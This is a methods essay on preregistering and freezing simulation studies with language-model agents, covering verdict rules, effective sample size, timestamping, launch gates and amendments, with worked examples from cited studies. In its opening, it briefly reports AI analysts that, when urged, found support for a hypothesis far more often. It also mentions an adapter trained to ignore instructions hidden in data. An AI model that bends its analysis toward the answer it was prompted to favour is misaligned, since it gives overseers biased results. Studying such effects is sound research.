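In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) told each AI analyst exactly which quantity to estimate and left only the method open. Of 4,946 analyses, 3,303 passed an AI auditor's check. Even among these, estimates of how television news relates to a mismatch between people's ideology and their policy views ranged from negative to positive. The analysts had chosen different control variables, regressions and ways of combining survey years. Depending on the dataset, analysts urged to find support for a hypothesis did so 34 to 66 percentage points more often than analysts told it was implausible.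 The most insistent prompt openly encouraged searching for a favourable result, so this gap measures how much freedom the method leaves rather than how much honest analysts disagree.

### From estimand to verdict

A plan therefore has to specify the whole calculation. In one invented study, 20 agents make promises to each other and then keep or break them. The researcher wants to know whether a public record of broken promises makes agents more reliable.

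| Step | What the plan might state |
|---|---|
| Estimand | The change in the share of promises kept when there is a public record, for one named model and one set of prompts |
| Estimator | In each run, promises kept divided by promises made after the warm-up; then the average difference between runs with and without the record |
| Unit of analysis | A pair of runs with the same seed, one in each condition |
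| Exclusions | Only runs in which the world's code crashed |
| Missing runs | If one run of a pair is lost, the next seed on a fixed list replaces the pair |
| Interval | 95 percent, calculated from the differences between paired runs |
| Several tests | One primary comparison; a Holm correction for the three secondary ones |
| Stopping rule | 100 pairs, with no look at the results before the last one |
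| Verdict rule | "Confirmed" if the whole interval is above 5 points, "not confirmed" if it is all below 5, otherwise "cannot answer" |

The last row refers to the whole interval because an estimate alone can pass narrowly, as happened in Qian's betting experiment. The main prediction was that differences in growth would match differences in information to within 0.05 nats for every pair of agents. The largest deviation was 0.0457, so the prediction passed. But the rule applied only to the estimate, and each underlying probability was an average of at most twelve replies. A repeat with fresh replies could plausibly produce a deviation above 0.05.

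### Why the run is usually the unit

Agents in the same run react to each other. If one starts breaking promises, others may follow, and by the end all 20 may behave alike. Counting them as 20 separate observations would then greatly overstate how much evidence the run provides.

The *effective sample size* corrects for this. If a study has n agent records from runs of m agents each, and r is the correlation between two agents in the same run, the records are worth about

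n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. The term (m − 1)r appears because each agent's result varies together with those of the m − 1 others, and this shared variation doesn't average out within the run. With 8 runs of 20 agents there are 160 records. At a correlation of 0.9, they are worth 160 / (1 + 19 × 0.9) = 160 / 18.1, or about 9. A researcher who treated all 160 as independent would report a standard error about four times too small.

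A correlation this high is realistic. In Qian's row of 16 positions, with the bonus γ at 6 and the incentive g at 0.7, the variance between runs was about 19.8 and the average variance within a run was 0.96, which implies a correlation of about 0.95.

A run can never provide more information than 1/r independent records, where r is the correlation between agents' records in the same run. At a correlation of 0.9 the limit is about 1.1, so adding agents to each run hardly helps. At 0.1 the limit is ten, so larger runs are more useful when agents mostly ignore each other. The simplest approach is to calculate one score per run and analyse those scores, which doesn't require knowing r.

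Sometimes the unit of analysis is larger than a run. *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory* (Nakayashiki, 2026) studies models that inherit one-line notes and may check the full record behind one of them before acting. An extra line specifies which record to check, by description, identifier, or both. One experiment used 72 artificial worlds written by language models, grouped into 36 families of two worlds on the same theme. Each world ran four times in each condition, but the unit in the significance test was the family. Adding the identifier to the description made Claude Opus 5 less likely to check the intended record in 34 of the 36 families.

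Dhuri faced a similar choice, because five models wrote programs for the same 50 tasks. A task that is easy to get wrong affects all five models, so the 250 comparisons are not independent. The plan made the separate analysis of each model primary and rejected a pooled significance test as *pseudoreplication* (counting dependent observations as independent).

The choice of unit also limits the conclusion, because running a thousand seeds on one model makes the estimate for that model very precise but provides no information about other models.

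### How many runs

If each run counts as a success or a failure, the standard error of the success rate p over n runs is again √(p(1 − p)/n). Solving for n gives

n = p(1 − p) / SE²

The worst case is p = 0.5, where a standard error of 0.05 requires 0.25 / 0.0025 = 100 runs and a standard error of 0.02 requires 0.25 / 0.0004 = 625. The 95 percent intervals are then about ±10 and ±4 percentage points. Estimating the difference between two separate conditions with the same precision requires twice as many runs in each.

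At Qian's average price per call, a run of 20 agents over 18 rounds costs about $1.14, so 100 runs cost about $114 and 625 cost about $710. The extra precision is worth paying for only if the verdict depends on it. Siepe and colleagues recommend a standard error well below the smallest difference that matters, and point out that more repetitions leave less money for testing more conditions. Even in their own worked example, they had to increase the number of repetitions after registration, because the registered number did not guarantee enough precision in the worst case.

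For a score on a continuous scale, the standard error is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation between runs and n is the number of runs. In the condition with γ at 6 and g at 0.7, s was 4.45 positions, so eight runs gave a standard error of 1.6. Reducing it to half a position would take about 80 runs.

The formula for a proportion fails when every run has the same result, since p(1 − p) is then zero. So does the *bootstrap*, which draws new samples from the observed runs to see how much the average varies. If all 40 runs succeed, every new sample also has a 100 percent success rate and the interval has no width. For several experiments, Nakayashiki registered *Wilson intervals*, which avoid this fault. When all n runs succeed, the lower end of the 95 percent interval is n / (n + 3.84), or 91 percent for 40 runs. For Qian's eight seeds it is only 68 percent, so even if all eight populations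 settle on the target, the true rate could be about two in three.

### The same seeds in both conditions

Researchers can often get more precision without more runs by using the same seeds in both conditions and comparing the results seed by seed. Anything a seed fixes, such as the order in which agents act, is then the same in both conditions and cancels out of the difference.

Qian's published results show how large the gain can be. The columns give each population's average position under four settings.

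| Seed | γ = 2, g = 2 | γ = 6, g = 2 | γ = 6, g = 0.7 | γ = 6.5, g = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.87 | 9.90 | 9.96 | 9.91 |
| 1 | 12.93 | 12.00 | 13.00 | 12.86 |
| 2 | 13.00 | 12.95 | 13.00 | 13.00 |
| 3 | 12.00 | 12.00 | 12.00 | 12.00 |
| 4 | 14.64 | 14.57 | 14.55 | 14.89 |
| 5 | 12.00 | 12.00 | 0.25 | 12.00 |
| 6 | 9.92 | 9.90 | 9.95 | 9.97 |
| 7 | 12.00 | 12.00 | 12.00 | 12.00 |
| Mean | 12.0 | 11.9 | 10.6 | 12.1 |

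Seed 4 ends near 14.6 and seed 0 near 9.9 in every column, presumably because each seed repeats the same random draws. The first two columns differ by 0.13 positions on average. The standard error of this difference is 0.78 if a researcher treats the columns as unrelated sets of eight runs, but 0.11 if it is calculated from the paired differences. Reaching 0.11 without pairing would take more than 40 times as many runs.

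Pairing helps less when the hosted model's own randomness causes more variation than the seed does. Researchers can check this in a pilot by running one condition twice with the same seeds. They also have to specify in the plan that the analysis is paired, so that nobody can pick the better interval afterwards.

### When runs fall into two groups

In the third column of the table, seven populations settled near the peak reward and one settled on the target. The mean of 10.6 and standard deviation of 4.45 describe neither group well. Without seed 5, they would be 12.1 and 1.7.

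When Qian raises the bonus for sitting on the target from 6 to 6.5, the population moves by less than half a position in seven seeds and jumps from 0.25 to 12 positions from the target in one. The mean is misleading here because it rises by 1.5 positions, which could be misread as a larger bonus driving agents away. Qian attributes the jump to noise in a population that can settle in either of two places.

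A better estimator is the share of runs that end nearer to the target than to the peak, together with the average position within each group. The rules can supply the boundary, which is position 6, halfway between the target and the peak. By that measure, one of eight runs ended nearer to the target before the change, and none of eight did after it. The Wilson intervals are 2 to 47 percent and 0 to 32 percent, so eight runs before and eight after are too few to tell whether the larger bonus had any effect.

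When two outcomes each reinforce themselves, as they do when agents earn a dividend for sitting together, researchers can suspect from the rules that runs will split between them, even if they can't be sure beforehand. The plan can then name the share of runs that reach each outcome as the primary measure and commit to publishing the result of every run, so that readers can see any grouping the researchers didn't anticipate.

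### Missing runs, several tests and early stopping

Even a few lost runs can decide a verdict. In one of Nakayashiki's experiments, 14 of 540 runs failed for technical reasons. The written plan had no rule for a run whose partner in the other condition was missing, so the rule was in effect set in the analysis code, which used only complete pairs. The estimated difference was 7.2 points, with an interval from 0.0 to 14.4. The verdict rule required the lower end to be above zero, so the result narrowly missed. It would have passed with one way of filling in the lost runs.

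For a later experiment, Nakayashiki calculated every comparison four times, filling in the missing runs as all failures, as all successes, in favour of the difference, and against it. Only one of the 64 results changed its label. A researcher can build this check into the verdict rule by returning "cannot answer" whenever the four calculations give different labels.

A study with several tests needs a correction if passing any one of them could count as a success. Dhuri applied the *Holm correction* to the tests of the five models, and all five passed. The correction sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

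If the verdict requires every test to pass, this correction is unnecessary, but a true theory becomes harder to confirm. Five independent tests that each have a 90 percent chance of passing will all pass only 59 percent of the time. Qian's overall rule combined the two experiments in this way. The betting experiment met all its main predictions, yet the verdict on the whole study was "cannot answer", because the population experiment could not test its theory. Qian also reported the two parts separately, but giving each its own verdict rule from the start would have been clearer.

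The stopping rule prevents researchers from ending the study when the results happen to look favorable. Someone who tests at the 5 percent level after each fifth of the data, and stops at the first significant result, has about a 14 percent chance of a false positive. A fixed number of runs is the simplest protection. A spending limit also works, because it doesn't depend on the results. Qian set one of $160 and fixed the order of the experiments so that running out of money would leave the most complete part finished. Within an experiment, it helps to run each seed in all conditions before starting the next, so that an early stop leaves complete pairs.

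### Trying the verdict rule on invented data

Before the freeze, researchers can check how often their rule gives the right verdict. They write a short program that generates fake results in the same format as the real ones, with a true effect they have chosen, then run the finished analysis on thousands of these data sets and count the verdicts. At a minimum, they should test no effect, an effect exactly on the rule's boundary, and the effect they expect.

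Some rules are simple enough to check by hand. One is Qian's requirement that three agents finish in the right order in at least four of five seeds. Three agents can finish in six orders, so if the order is random each seed has a chance of 1/6. The chance of at least four successes is

5 × (1/6)⁴ × (5/6) + (1/6)⁵ = 26/7,776 ≈ 0.3 percent

The same calculation for other true rates, and for a larger study, gives:

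| True chance of the right order in one seed | Passes "at least 4 of 5" | Passes "at least 12 of 20" |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 (random order) | 0.3 percent | 0.0015 percent |
| 50 percent | 19 percent | 25 percent |
| 80 percent | 74 percent | 99 percent |
| 90 percent | 92 percent | Over 99.9 percent |

Qian's rule therefore protects well against accepting a random order. But if the theory holds in 80 percent of markets, the rule rejects it about one time in four. A rule with 20 seeds and a lower threshold almost never rejects such a theory, but it accepts an order that is right only half the time slightly more often.

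The invented data have to share the awkward features of real data. If the program draws 160 independent agents, the test won't reveal the error in an analysis that counts agents as independent. The program should therefore generate whole runs, including some with ties, some that split into two groups and some that are missing.

Invented data also reveal mistakes in the analysis code. In Nakayashiki's first experiment, a letter in the notes indicated which of two plans was active, and the letters were swapped between runs to cancel out any preference for one letter. The analysis code did not convert the letters back into plans, so the first report gave the wrong effect size and the wrong verdict. A review later found the error, but running the code on invented data with a known effect and swapped letters would probably have exposed it before the report.

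### Freezing in two stages

Researchers can't always calculate the *power*, the chance of a clear verdict, when they first write the plan, because they may not know how much usable material they will have. Nakayashiki solved this with two freezes in an experiment on an *adapter*, an add-on that trains a model to ignore instructions hidden in data. In a small Llama model, adding the identifier to the description made the model check the intended record more often. Nakayashiki tested whether this advantage shrank as the adapter became stronger.

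In an earlier experiment with 36 families of worlds, the advantage fell by 17.5 points, with an interval from 8.1 to 26.7. The frozen rule required the whole interval to lie above 10 points, so the result did not meet it. In simulations run beforehand, the power was only 62 to 78 percent for a fall of roughly the size Nakayashiki had previously observed.

The new experiment needed more families, but language models wrote the worlds and automatic checks rejected some of them, so nobody could know the final number. The work therefore went in this order:

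1. Nakayashiki froze the design, the tools and the inputs for generating worlds.
2. The generation produced 292 usable families, which joined 45 from earlier work to make 337.
3. A simulator invented results for 337 families under 142 combinations of assumptions. If the true fall was exactly 10 points, the rule wrongly passed 1.8 to 3.2 percent of the time, close to the intended 2.5 percent. If the fall was as large as in the earlier experiment, the rule passed at least 98 percent of the time.
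4. Because the power was high enough, a preset gate labelled both planned claims, one for each of two adapters, as confirmatory.
5. Nakayashiki froze the complete package and only then ran the experiment.

With the first adapter, the advantage fell by 16.6 points (interval 13.8 to 19.4), and the claim passed. The estimate was close to the earlier 17.5, but with nine times as many families, the interval was less than a third as wide. With the second adapter, the advantage fell by 11.8 points (interval 9.3 to 14.3), which did not meet the rule. Nakayashiki notes that this failure doesn't mean the advantage stayed the same, and that one pass and one failure don't show that the adapters differ.

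The labels are most useful when the power is too low. One part of the earlier experiment had a simulated power of 76 to 89 percent, below the gate, so Nakayashiki registered it as descriptive before the freeze. It later met its criterion but kept the weaker label. Without a label set in advance, a researcher could call such a result confirmatory if it passed and exploratory if it failed.

Reviewers found that an early version of Nakayashiki's simulator produced smaller changes than its settings were meant to give. The expected effect came from an earlier experiment that shared some worlds with the new one. The two freezes kept the new results out of the plan, but the design still depended on the old ones.

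### An answer for every possible data set

An estimator should return an answer whatever the agents do, even if the answer is "cannot answer". Qian's comparison of the two levers failed this test, because without a qualifying condition it had no threshold. The plan had set that threshold at a *noise floor* of

σ × √(2/8)

where σ is the typical standard deviation between seeds in the qualifying conditions. The square root comes from comparing two averages of eight runs each.

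Other results could also have broken the rule. In the second of the two places where Qian compared the levers, every population stayed on the target whichever lever moved. Both effects were zero, so the ratio the rule used to compare them was undefined. If a condition had qualified but all its seeds had ended in the same place, σ would have been zero and any change, however small, would have exceeded the floor. Even in ordinary cases the floor is only one standard error, which chance alone exceeds about a third of the time.

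Frozen analysis code can fail in the same way. One model in Nakayashiki's experiments returned 2,064 replies, none of them valid, which would have crashed the frozen analysis. Nakayashiki left that model out of the input so the code could run unchanged, and disclosed the exclusion.

Researchers can find most of these gaps before the freeze by feeding the analysis a few extreme data sets:

- every run has the same score, or every score is zero
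- no condition qualifies, or only one does
- every reply in one condition is unreadable
- half of every pair is missing

The invented plan for the promise game would also fail if agents made no promises in a run, because the share they kept would be zero divided by zero. This could easily happen more often with a public record, because cautious agents might stop promising anything. Dropping those runs would then leave out part of the record's effect. The researcher could instead measure promises kept per agent, which is always defined. But that is a different estimand, because it falls when agents promise less, even if they keep every promise. The plan has to specify which of the two the study will estimate.

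## Freezing the package and proving when it was frozen

Once researchers have settled the simulated world, the referee, the constants and the estimators, they freeze all of them together. A written plan isn't enough on its own because researchers could still change the code. For example, if they change how the referee's code detects broken promises, the results can change even though the plan stays the same.

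### What goes into the package

| Part | What to store |
|---|---|
| Plan | Hypotheses, conditions, constants and the reason for each, exclusions |
| World code | The source, the exact version of every library it uses, and the finished program |
| Referee | Its code, or the judge's model version and prompt, plus the records with known answers that it has to score correctly |
| Analysis code | The scripts, and the mock data on which they have already reached every possible verdict |
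| Prompts | The full text that the model will receive, with all blanks filled in |
| Model identifiers | Provider, exact version and settings, or the file itself if the weights are downloadable |
| Seeds | The complete list, including replacements for void runs, or the rule that will draw them |
| Budget | The most that the study may spend, and the order of the runs |
| Verdict rule | Working code that can also return "cannot answer" |
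| History of pilots | Every trial, including failed ones, and who read the results |

Software versions are easy to leave vague. The worked example in the ADEMP-PreReg template by Siepe and colleagues specifies R version 4.3.1 but lists the R packages only "in their most recent versions", which will mean different versions a year later. The plan also includes saving a list of the installed versions with the results, so readers can see which package versions ran but can't check them against the plan.

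Sakib also froze the rules for restarting crashed training runs and a history of the plan's three drafts. In one draft, Sakib claimed that giving all attempts at a task the same random faults reduces variance in general. The history shows that Sakib replaced this claim with a narrower one before the freeze.

### Dating the package

A *cryptographic hash* is a short string of characters that a fixed calculation, such as SHA-256, produces from a file. Changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. Researchers can hash every file in the package, list the hashes in another file, and hash that list, so that they have to date only one hash.

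| Method | Who sets the date | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Entry in a registry such as OSF | The registry | The uploaded documents existed by that date |
| Commit in the author's own repository | The author's computer | Very little to an outsider |
| Public push, or a copy in an outside archive | The hosting site or the archive | The committed files existed by the date of the push or copy |
| Published hash without a timestamp | Nobody | The published file is the one that the author hashed |
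| RFC 3161 timestamp | An independent timestamp authority | A file with this hash existed by that time |

A *commit* is a saved step in a version-control program such as Git. Its date comes from the clock on the author's computer, but the author can set it by hand. Until somebody else has a copy, the author can rewrite the whole history. Once a copy exists elsewhere, rewriting it unnoticed is hard, because each commit's identifier is a hash that also covers the previous commit. A published sequence of commits like Qian's is therefore good evidence of the order of the steps, if the author published each one as it happened. A hosting site may still show the author's date for a commit, so a copy in an independent archive is easier to rely on.

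RFC 3161 is an internet standard for timestamps. The researcher sends a hash of the plan to a timestamp authority, which adds the time, signs both and returns them in a small file called a token. Anyone can later check the signature. The authority never receives the plan, so it can stay private until publication. Sakib obtained tokens from two authorities and published them with the commands for checking them, so readers don't have to trust one authority's clock.

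*What Does a Harness Repair?* (Xu and Chen, 2026) reports four preregistered studies of *harnesses* (the prompts, token limits and parsing code around a language model). Xu and Chen recorded the freeze times of the first three studies only in a private repository so, as they point out, readers can use the published hashes to check which file they froze, but not when. They registered the fourth study's plan on OSF four minutes before the commit that froze it.

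None of these methods shows that a researcher timestamped only one plan. Someone could timestamp one plan predicting that A beats B and another predicting the opposite, then publish whichever came true. The timestamp authority receives only hashes, so the other plan can stay hidden. This trick is riskier with a registry whose entries eventually become public.

### Runs made before the date

A timestamp proves that the plan existed by a certain date, but not that no simulations were run before then. A researcher can run a simulation on Monday, write a plan on Tuesday that predicts the results, timestamp it, and run everything again on Wednesday. Every date in the published record would be correct. A drug trial is harder to rehearse this way because patients and hospitals keep their own records of when it began.

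Siepe and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their template, and *Why, when, and how to (or not to) preregister a simulation study* lists safeguards against registering after the fact among the practical challenges specific to simulations. In Sakib's study, a training run finished before the freeze. Readers know this only because Sakib disclosed it, since the two timestamp tokens would look the same without the disclosure.

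Siepe and colleagues suggest tying the seed to a future event, such as a lottery draw. The plan might state that the researcher will take the numbers from the first national draw at least two days after registration, append the run number, hash the resulting text, and use the first eight characters of the hash as the seed. Nobody can know these seeds in advance, so the reported runs must have happened after the draw. The seeds also have to affect the records in a way readers can check. For example, if the seeds determine how the code shuffles the agents, a reader can recompute the shuffles and compare them with the records.

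Taking the seeds from a lottery works well against a researcher who keeps trying new batches of seeds until one gives a positive result, because the lottery allows only one batch. It doesn't stop anyone from exploring beforehand with other seeds. A researcher who has already found the one payoff at which condition A clearly beats condition B will almost certainly get the same result with whatever seeds the lottery produces.

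Hosted models can answer differently under the same seed, so a researcher could still run the lottery's seeds five times and report only the best set of results.

Logs can help detect this. Siepe and colleagues mention time-stamped runs on a shared server, and a model provider's usage records serve the same purpose. A study the size of Qian's population experiment, with 72 runs of 20 agents over 18 rounds and one call per agent per round, needs 25,920 calls. If the researcher opens a separate account for the study and its records show 130,000 calls, the extra calls need an explanation. But the records don't include calls made through another account, or runs of a downloaded model on the researcher's own machine.

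A complete cache of calls, with the time and the provider's identifier for each reply, lets others look for gaps, but it can't show what the researcher left out. Some researchers also can't publish their cache. In their fourth study, Xu and Chen saved the full text of each request before sending it, but they will not release their run logs because the logs contain questions from the benchmarks.

A signed statement covers what no log can, including runs on private machines and results that somebody only glanced at. It depends entirely on the signers' honesty, but a specific statement, such as a list of the prompts, models and conditions already tried, is harder to make misleading than a general one. "We had run no simulations" leaves room for excuses about what counts as a simulation.

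The strongest of these remedies is for an outside group to take the frozen package, run it once from its own account and publish the results, whatever they are. Runs cost little, which makes secret rehearsals easy but also makes this remedy affordable. The outside group can vouch for its own run, but it can't know how the author chose the payoffs. If it uses a model released after the registration, at least nobody can have tuned the payoffs on that model.

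### Checking the code that ran

A perfectly dated package is of little use if a different program produces the results. Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, simulated a mining settlement in which code accepts or refuses every action its inhabitants attempt. In one experiment they replaced the scripted inhabitants with a panel running on a language model. For that experiment and one other, they wrote a *launch gate* that compared three things with the frozen record and blocked the run if any of them differed:

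- the commit of the source code
- the hash of the compiled package, which is the form in which the computer runs the code
- the hash of the runtime image, a file that bundles the program with its libraries and system software

They added the second and third checks because two versions with the same source can behave differently once compiled. This can happen when somebody updates the source but the machine still has an old build installed.

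Two other experiments had no such gate. Marsden and colleagues later used surviving records to identify the images those experiments had run, but they don't count this as a control, since nothing would have stopped a wrong image from running. For the first part of the project, they recorded the image only by its tag, a name that anyone with access can move to a different image. They have since recovered its hash, but the image is gone, so nobody can inspect its libraries. Researchers should archive the image as well as its hash.

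The same kind of check can catch a missing file. In Xu and Chen's second study, a frozen list of questions to exclude from the analysis was missing from the rented machine. The program stopped before anyone had read a result, and Xu and Chen then copied the list across and confirmed its hash.

A launch gate can't verify that the frozen code is correct. In the project that led to Xu and Chen's studies, the program sent the model the correct answer along with each question, as though the model had already given it. Repeating the experiment on new questions didn't expose the fault, because every call contained it. Xu and Chen found the fault by comparing the prompt length reported by the server with the length they had meant to send. The difference was exactly the length of the answer. In later tests, this comparison raised no false alarms on seven fault-free versions of their pipeline. Researchers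 can run it on every call, including calls to hosted models if the provider reports how many tokens it received.

### The same name, a different model

The launch gate covers only files that the researchers hold. With a hosted model, they send text to a model name, and the provider decides which system responds. The provider may assign the name to newer weights, or keep the weights and change the software, hardware, numerical precision, or hidden instructions and filters around the model.

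Xu and Chen measured two of these effects on a small model they ran themselves. The model's file contained a separate output layer, but its settings indicated that it had none. Older versions of vLLM, a program for running language models, followed the settings and silently discarded the layer, so two people could load identical files and run different models. Discarding the layer changed the model's accuracy by no more than 1.4 percentage points. When they ran the model with the same software on two types of graphics card, about 58 percent of the replies differed, but all nine conclusions they recalculated stayed the same. A provider can make either kind of change without its customers knowing.

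Researchers can look for such changes by sending a fixed set of test prompts at the freeze, at the start of the main run and at the end. When Xu and Chen had to move to another card of the same type halfway through a study, they repeated 900 calls for each model and got identical replies, as their plan required. Hosted models rarely give identical replies, so researchers have to compare how often they give each answer. If a model cooperates about half the time in 200 test calls on each of two dates, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.25 / 200), or 5 percentage points. A shift of less than about 10 points could easily go undetected. Alternating the conditions throughout the study helps because an undetected change then affects all of them about equally.

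### What the researchers already knew

No remedy can rule out earlier runs, so readers depend on researchers to state what they had seen before the freeze. Xu and Chen state this separately for each study.

| Study | What they knew when they froze the plan |
|---|---|
| First | A pilot on 700 questions, which had shown the likely direction of two of the four hypotheses |
| Second | All results of the first study |
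| Third | All results of the first two, and one setting's accuracy on 200 screening questions per model and benchmark |
| Fourth | The earlier results, and a pilot that led them to add one of the four comparisons |

In the second study, an automatic search for better prompts had raised one model's accuracy by 34 points, but the result was not detectably better than giving the same answer to every question. The third study tested whether this would happen again with other models and tasks. Xu and Chen write that this study is "not blind to the pattern" its new hypothesis tests, but they had sent the models no replication or test questions for it before the freeze. In all four confirmatory comparisons, the new prompts clearly beat the constant answer, so any influence the earlier result had on the design did not lead to a confirmation of the pattern.

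Xu and Chen also report that earlier work had already used most of the questions about ageing, with other settings. They left 371 test questions out of the main analysis because the previous project had set them aside and later used them, and they ran a separate analysis that included them.

A researcher studying the invented promise game could similarly disclose that they tried six prompts on two models, made 14 pilot runs without the public record of broken promises and three with it, and saw the share of promises kept in all 17 runs before choosing the 5-point threshold. Readers would then know that the researcher could have tuned the threshold to fit those results, but could not have tuned the choice of seeds if a later lottery drew them.

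## Changing the plan after the freeze and reaching the verdict

A frozen package can still contain mistakes, which often show up during the runs. A provider may reject a setting that the plan relies on, or most of the replies may be unreadable. Researchers may then have to change the plan to collect data that can answer their question, but they lose the benefit of the freeze if they change it freely. They need a way to repair a fault without choosing the repair for its effect on the result.

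### Repairing a fault

1. Stop the runs and leave every file as it is.
2. Write down what each person has seen so far: counts of crashes and unreadable replies, scores of single runs, or the comparison between conditions.
3. Decide whether the fault shows without reference to the hypothesis. Someone who doesn't know which result the researchers hope for should be able to recognise it from the prompts, the code or the counts.
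4. Write the amendment, covering the fault, the change, the runs it governs and what people had seen. Date it in the same way as the original plan.
5. Rerun everything the fault touched, including runs with welcome results, and nothing else.
6. Keep the old plan, code and data next to the new ones, and report what both versions give.

The invented promise game compares runs with and without a public record of broken promises. Suppose that after 40 of the 100 planned pairs, the length limit has cut off 18 percent of replies in the runs with the record and 3 percent in the others. The researcher can raise the limit for both conditions and rerun all 40 pairs, because anyone reading the log would call the cutoffs a fault and nobody has looked at how many promises the agents kept.

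Suppose instead that the researcher finishes all 100 pairs, finds that the record made no difference, and looks for a reason. The researcher discovers that the referee misses promises phrased as "you can count on me". This fault is just as real, but the researcher probably wouldn't have looked for it if the record had seemed to work. Debugging only disappointing results biases the findings towards the hypothesis, even if every repair is correct. The researcher should still fix the referee, but report the frozen referee's result first and explain what prompted the search.

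### What a change does to the claim

An *amendment* is a change to the plan that researchers record before the runs it applies to. A *deviation* is a departure from the plan that they make or discover after seeing the results it affects.

| What happened | What it does to the claim |
|---|---|
| Researchers changed the plan before anyone had seen relevant results | The prediction stays confirmatory under the amended plan |
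| They saw results from faulty runs and recorded the change before rerunning | The new runs can still refute the prediction, but the decision to rerun may have depended on the old results, so readers need both |
| They changed the analysis after seeing the results | The frozen analysis gives the verdict if it can still run, and the new one is exploratory |
| They found afterwards that some runs had departed from the plan | The verdict is secure only if it survives every reasonable way of treating those runs |

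Even an amendment made in complete ignorance of the results can change what a pass means, as happened in one of Qian's experiments.

### Three amendments to one study

Qian made the simplest amendment before the capability gate, leaving out the temperature parameter because the provider's models rejected it. No results existed yet, and there was no other value to choose. Qian argues that the provider's default setting is probably noisier than the one in the earlier small-model experiments, which makes the thresholds harder to pass. This is true of thresholds that require agents to gather in one place, but extra noise would have made the variance floor easier to reach because it required agents to stay spread out.

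The next amendment came after the main plan but before any run of either main experiment. It corrected two specifications that contradicted the design. One was the market test in which no agent was better informed than another. The other was the band for two jointly informative signals, which no agents could meet because multiplying two 50–50 reports gives 50–50.

Qian kept the band at 0.347 nats, and a single copy of the model that saw both signals gained 0.621 nats, 90 percent of the maximum. The amended test shows that a single agent can solve a puzzle when it has both signals, but the original test was about two agents pooling their reports.

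The old multiplication stayed in the plan as a secondary check. It returned zero for the puzzle, as the algebra requires. Qian had expected it to agree with the new method in the other arrangements of signals, but the two differed by up to 0.466 nats. The main text reports this disagreement, but an appendix lists the expectation as confirmed.

The last amendment followed a faulty first pass of the betting experiment:

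- Only 36 percent of the bets in the live market were readable.
- The prompt for the two-signal puzzle told the model that it did not see a signal, and then showed it that signal.
- The analysis code noted when too many replies were unreadable, but did not exclude the affected data from the verdict as the plan required.

Qian told agents to state their answer before any reasoning, raised the length limit, allowed one retry for badly formatted replies, and required at least 90 percent of market bets to be readable. The rerun covered the whole market and three of the five arrangements of signals. Qian kept the original data for the other two, on the principle of never recollecting data that have passed the checks, regardless of the results. The final results therefore come from two sets of instructions, and asking for the answer first may change the answer.

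This amendment was blind only to the outcomes of the rerun, though Qian describes all three amendments as blind to outcomes. It explains how the filled-in bets had caused the changes in wealth in the first pass, so Qian had evidently looked at the market's results before writing it.

There was still little room to influence the conclusion. Anyone can count unreadable replies or notice that a prompt contradicts itself. The frozen checks had flagged the faulty parts, no acceptance band changed, and the population experiment had not begun. But the paper does not give the first-pass figures for the predictions it tested again. Readers would want to know if any of them failed at first and then passed, and the published store of replies may allow someone to work this out.

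### What to do with faulty runs

Dhuri, who compared programs written with and without a list of requirements, adopted a *one-shot rule* that forbids regenerating an output for any reason once generation begins. This stops a researcher from replacing disappointing outputs. Any later change can affect only the scoring, and Dhuri must then log the change and rescore everything. Dhuri added the rule to the plan in the last of four dated addenda, on the day generation began.

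After publication, Dhuri discovered the 16 truncated programs, which the rule barred replacing. Dhuri already knew the results, so new programs would have been second attempts, even though 16 more calls would have cost almost nothing in a study that had cost less than $20. Dhuri kept the files as they were and repeated the analysis without any pair that contained a truncated program. For Claude, which had written 14 of the 16, the list's advantage rose from 0.68 to 0.84 defects per task. The conclusions for all five models held.

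The rule depends on what counts as an output. Empty replies don't count, so the program retries until it gets a non-empty one. Claude's first length limit was so low that several answers in the condition with the list came back empty. Dhuri raised the limit from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens and resumed. This followed the rule, but it meant the program attempted those answers again under a higher limit.

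Researchers can instead void a faulty run and replace it. When Marsden and colleagues could not interpret a run of their simulated mining settlement, they counted it as an equipment failure, not as a result about the inhabitants. They voided five of the twelve runs with a language-model panel because the records left doubt about which model had answered, then ran replacements with a stricter check on the model's identity.

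A scripted inhabitant behaves the same way each time it runs under the same seed, so rerunning it gives no chance of a different result. The panel could behave differently each time, so each of its replacement runs was a new draw. For those runs, it matters whether anyone had scored the old run before voiding it.

Marsden and colleagues destroyed a contaminated first collection before inspecting it. This removed the temptation to use it, but nobody can check that the contamination was real. They could have encrypted the files and given someone else the key, which would have kept the evidence and still prevented them from looking. They kept their other retired runs and labeled them.

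Some faults can be corrected without new runs. Chen's faulty scoring code had affected only the labels, and the agents' actions were still on file. A rerun would have produced different conversations, since the provider offered neither a working seed nor a permanently fixed model version, so Chen replayed the recorded actions instead. In Chen's tests, the replay reproduced the original labels of all 137 runs that had never passed through the faulty code, and all 33,402 tool responses matched the recorded ones character for character. Correcting the labels turned 1,244 successes into failures and no failures into successes, as this fault should. Chen published the old and new labels side by side.

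### Changing the design between stages

A design change after a pilot is easier to defend if a frozen rule required it. Chen was also studying how often an agent's conversation *collapses*, meaning that the agent keeps sending nearly empty replies and stops making progress. The plan included an agent from another company, but its conversations did not collapse in any of 120 pilot runs, and a preregistered stopping rule required Chen to drop that agent. Chen did not choose the remaining comparison for its result, but the study can no longer show whether its findings hold for another company's models. Zero collapses in 120 runs is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5 percent (1 − 0.05^(1/120)).

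In the same study, Chen planned to have a judge check 200 collapsed runs but found only 106 in the archive and used them all. Chen reports both this change and the earlier one as deviations, although the earlier one followed a rule and this one left no choice about which runs to check.

In a longer project, researchers can freeze a series of plans. Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, studied what goes wrong in merging specialised versions of a language model by adding together the changes to their weights. Versions 1.0 to 1.4 of the plan came before the first results. Version 1.5 came after them but applied only to the next experiments, so the old rules still applied to the first verdict.

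Zhu predicted with 60 percent confidence that wrapping a prompt in an instruction template would reduce a measure of interference inside the merged model. The measure increased in all three seeds. Zhu recorded the prediction as failed instead of rewriting it to look like a success, then froze new predictions to test the reversed idea on new data.

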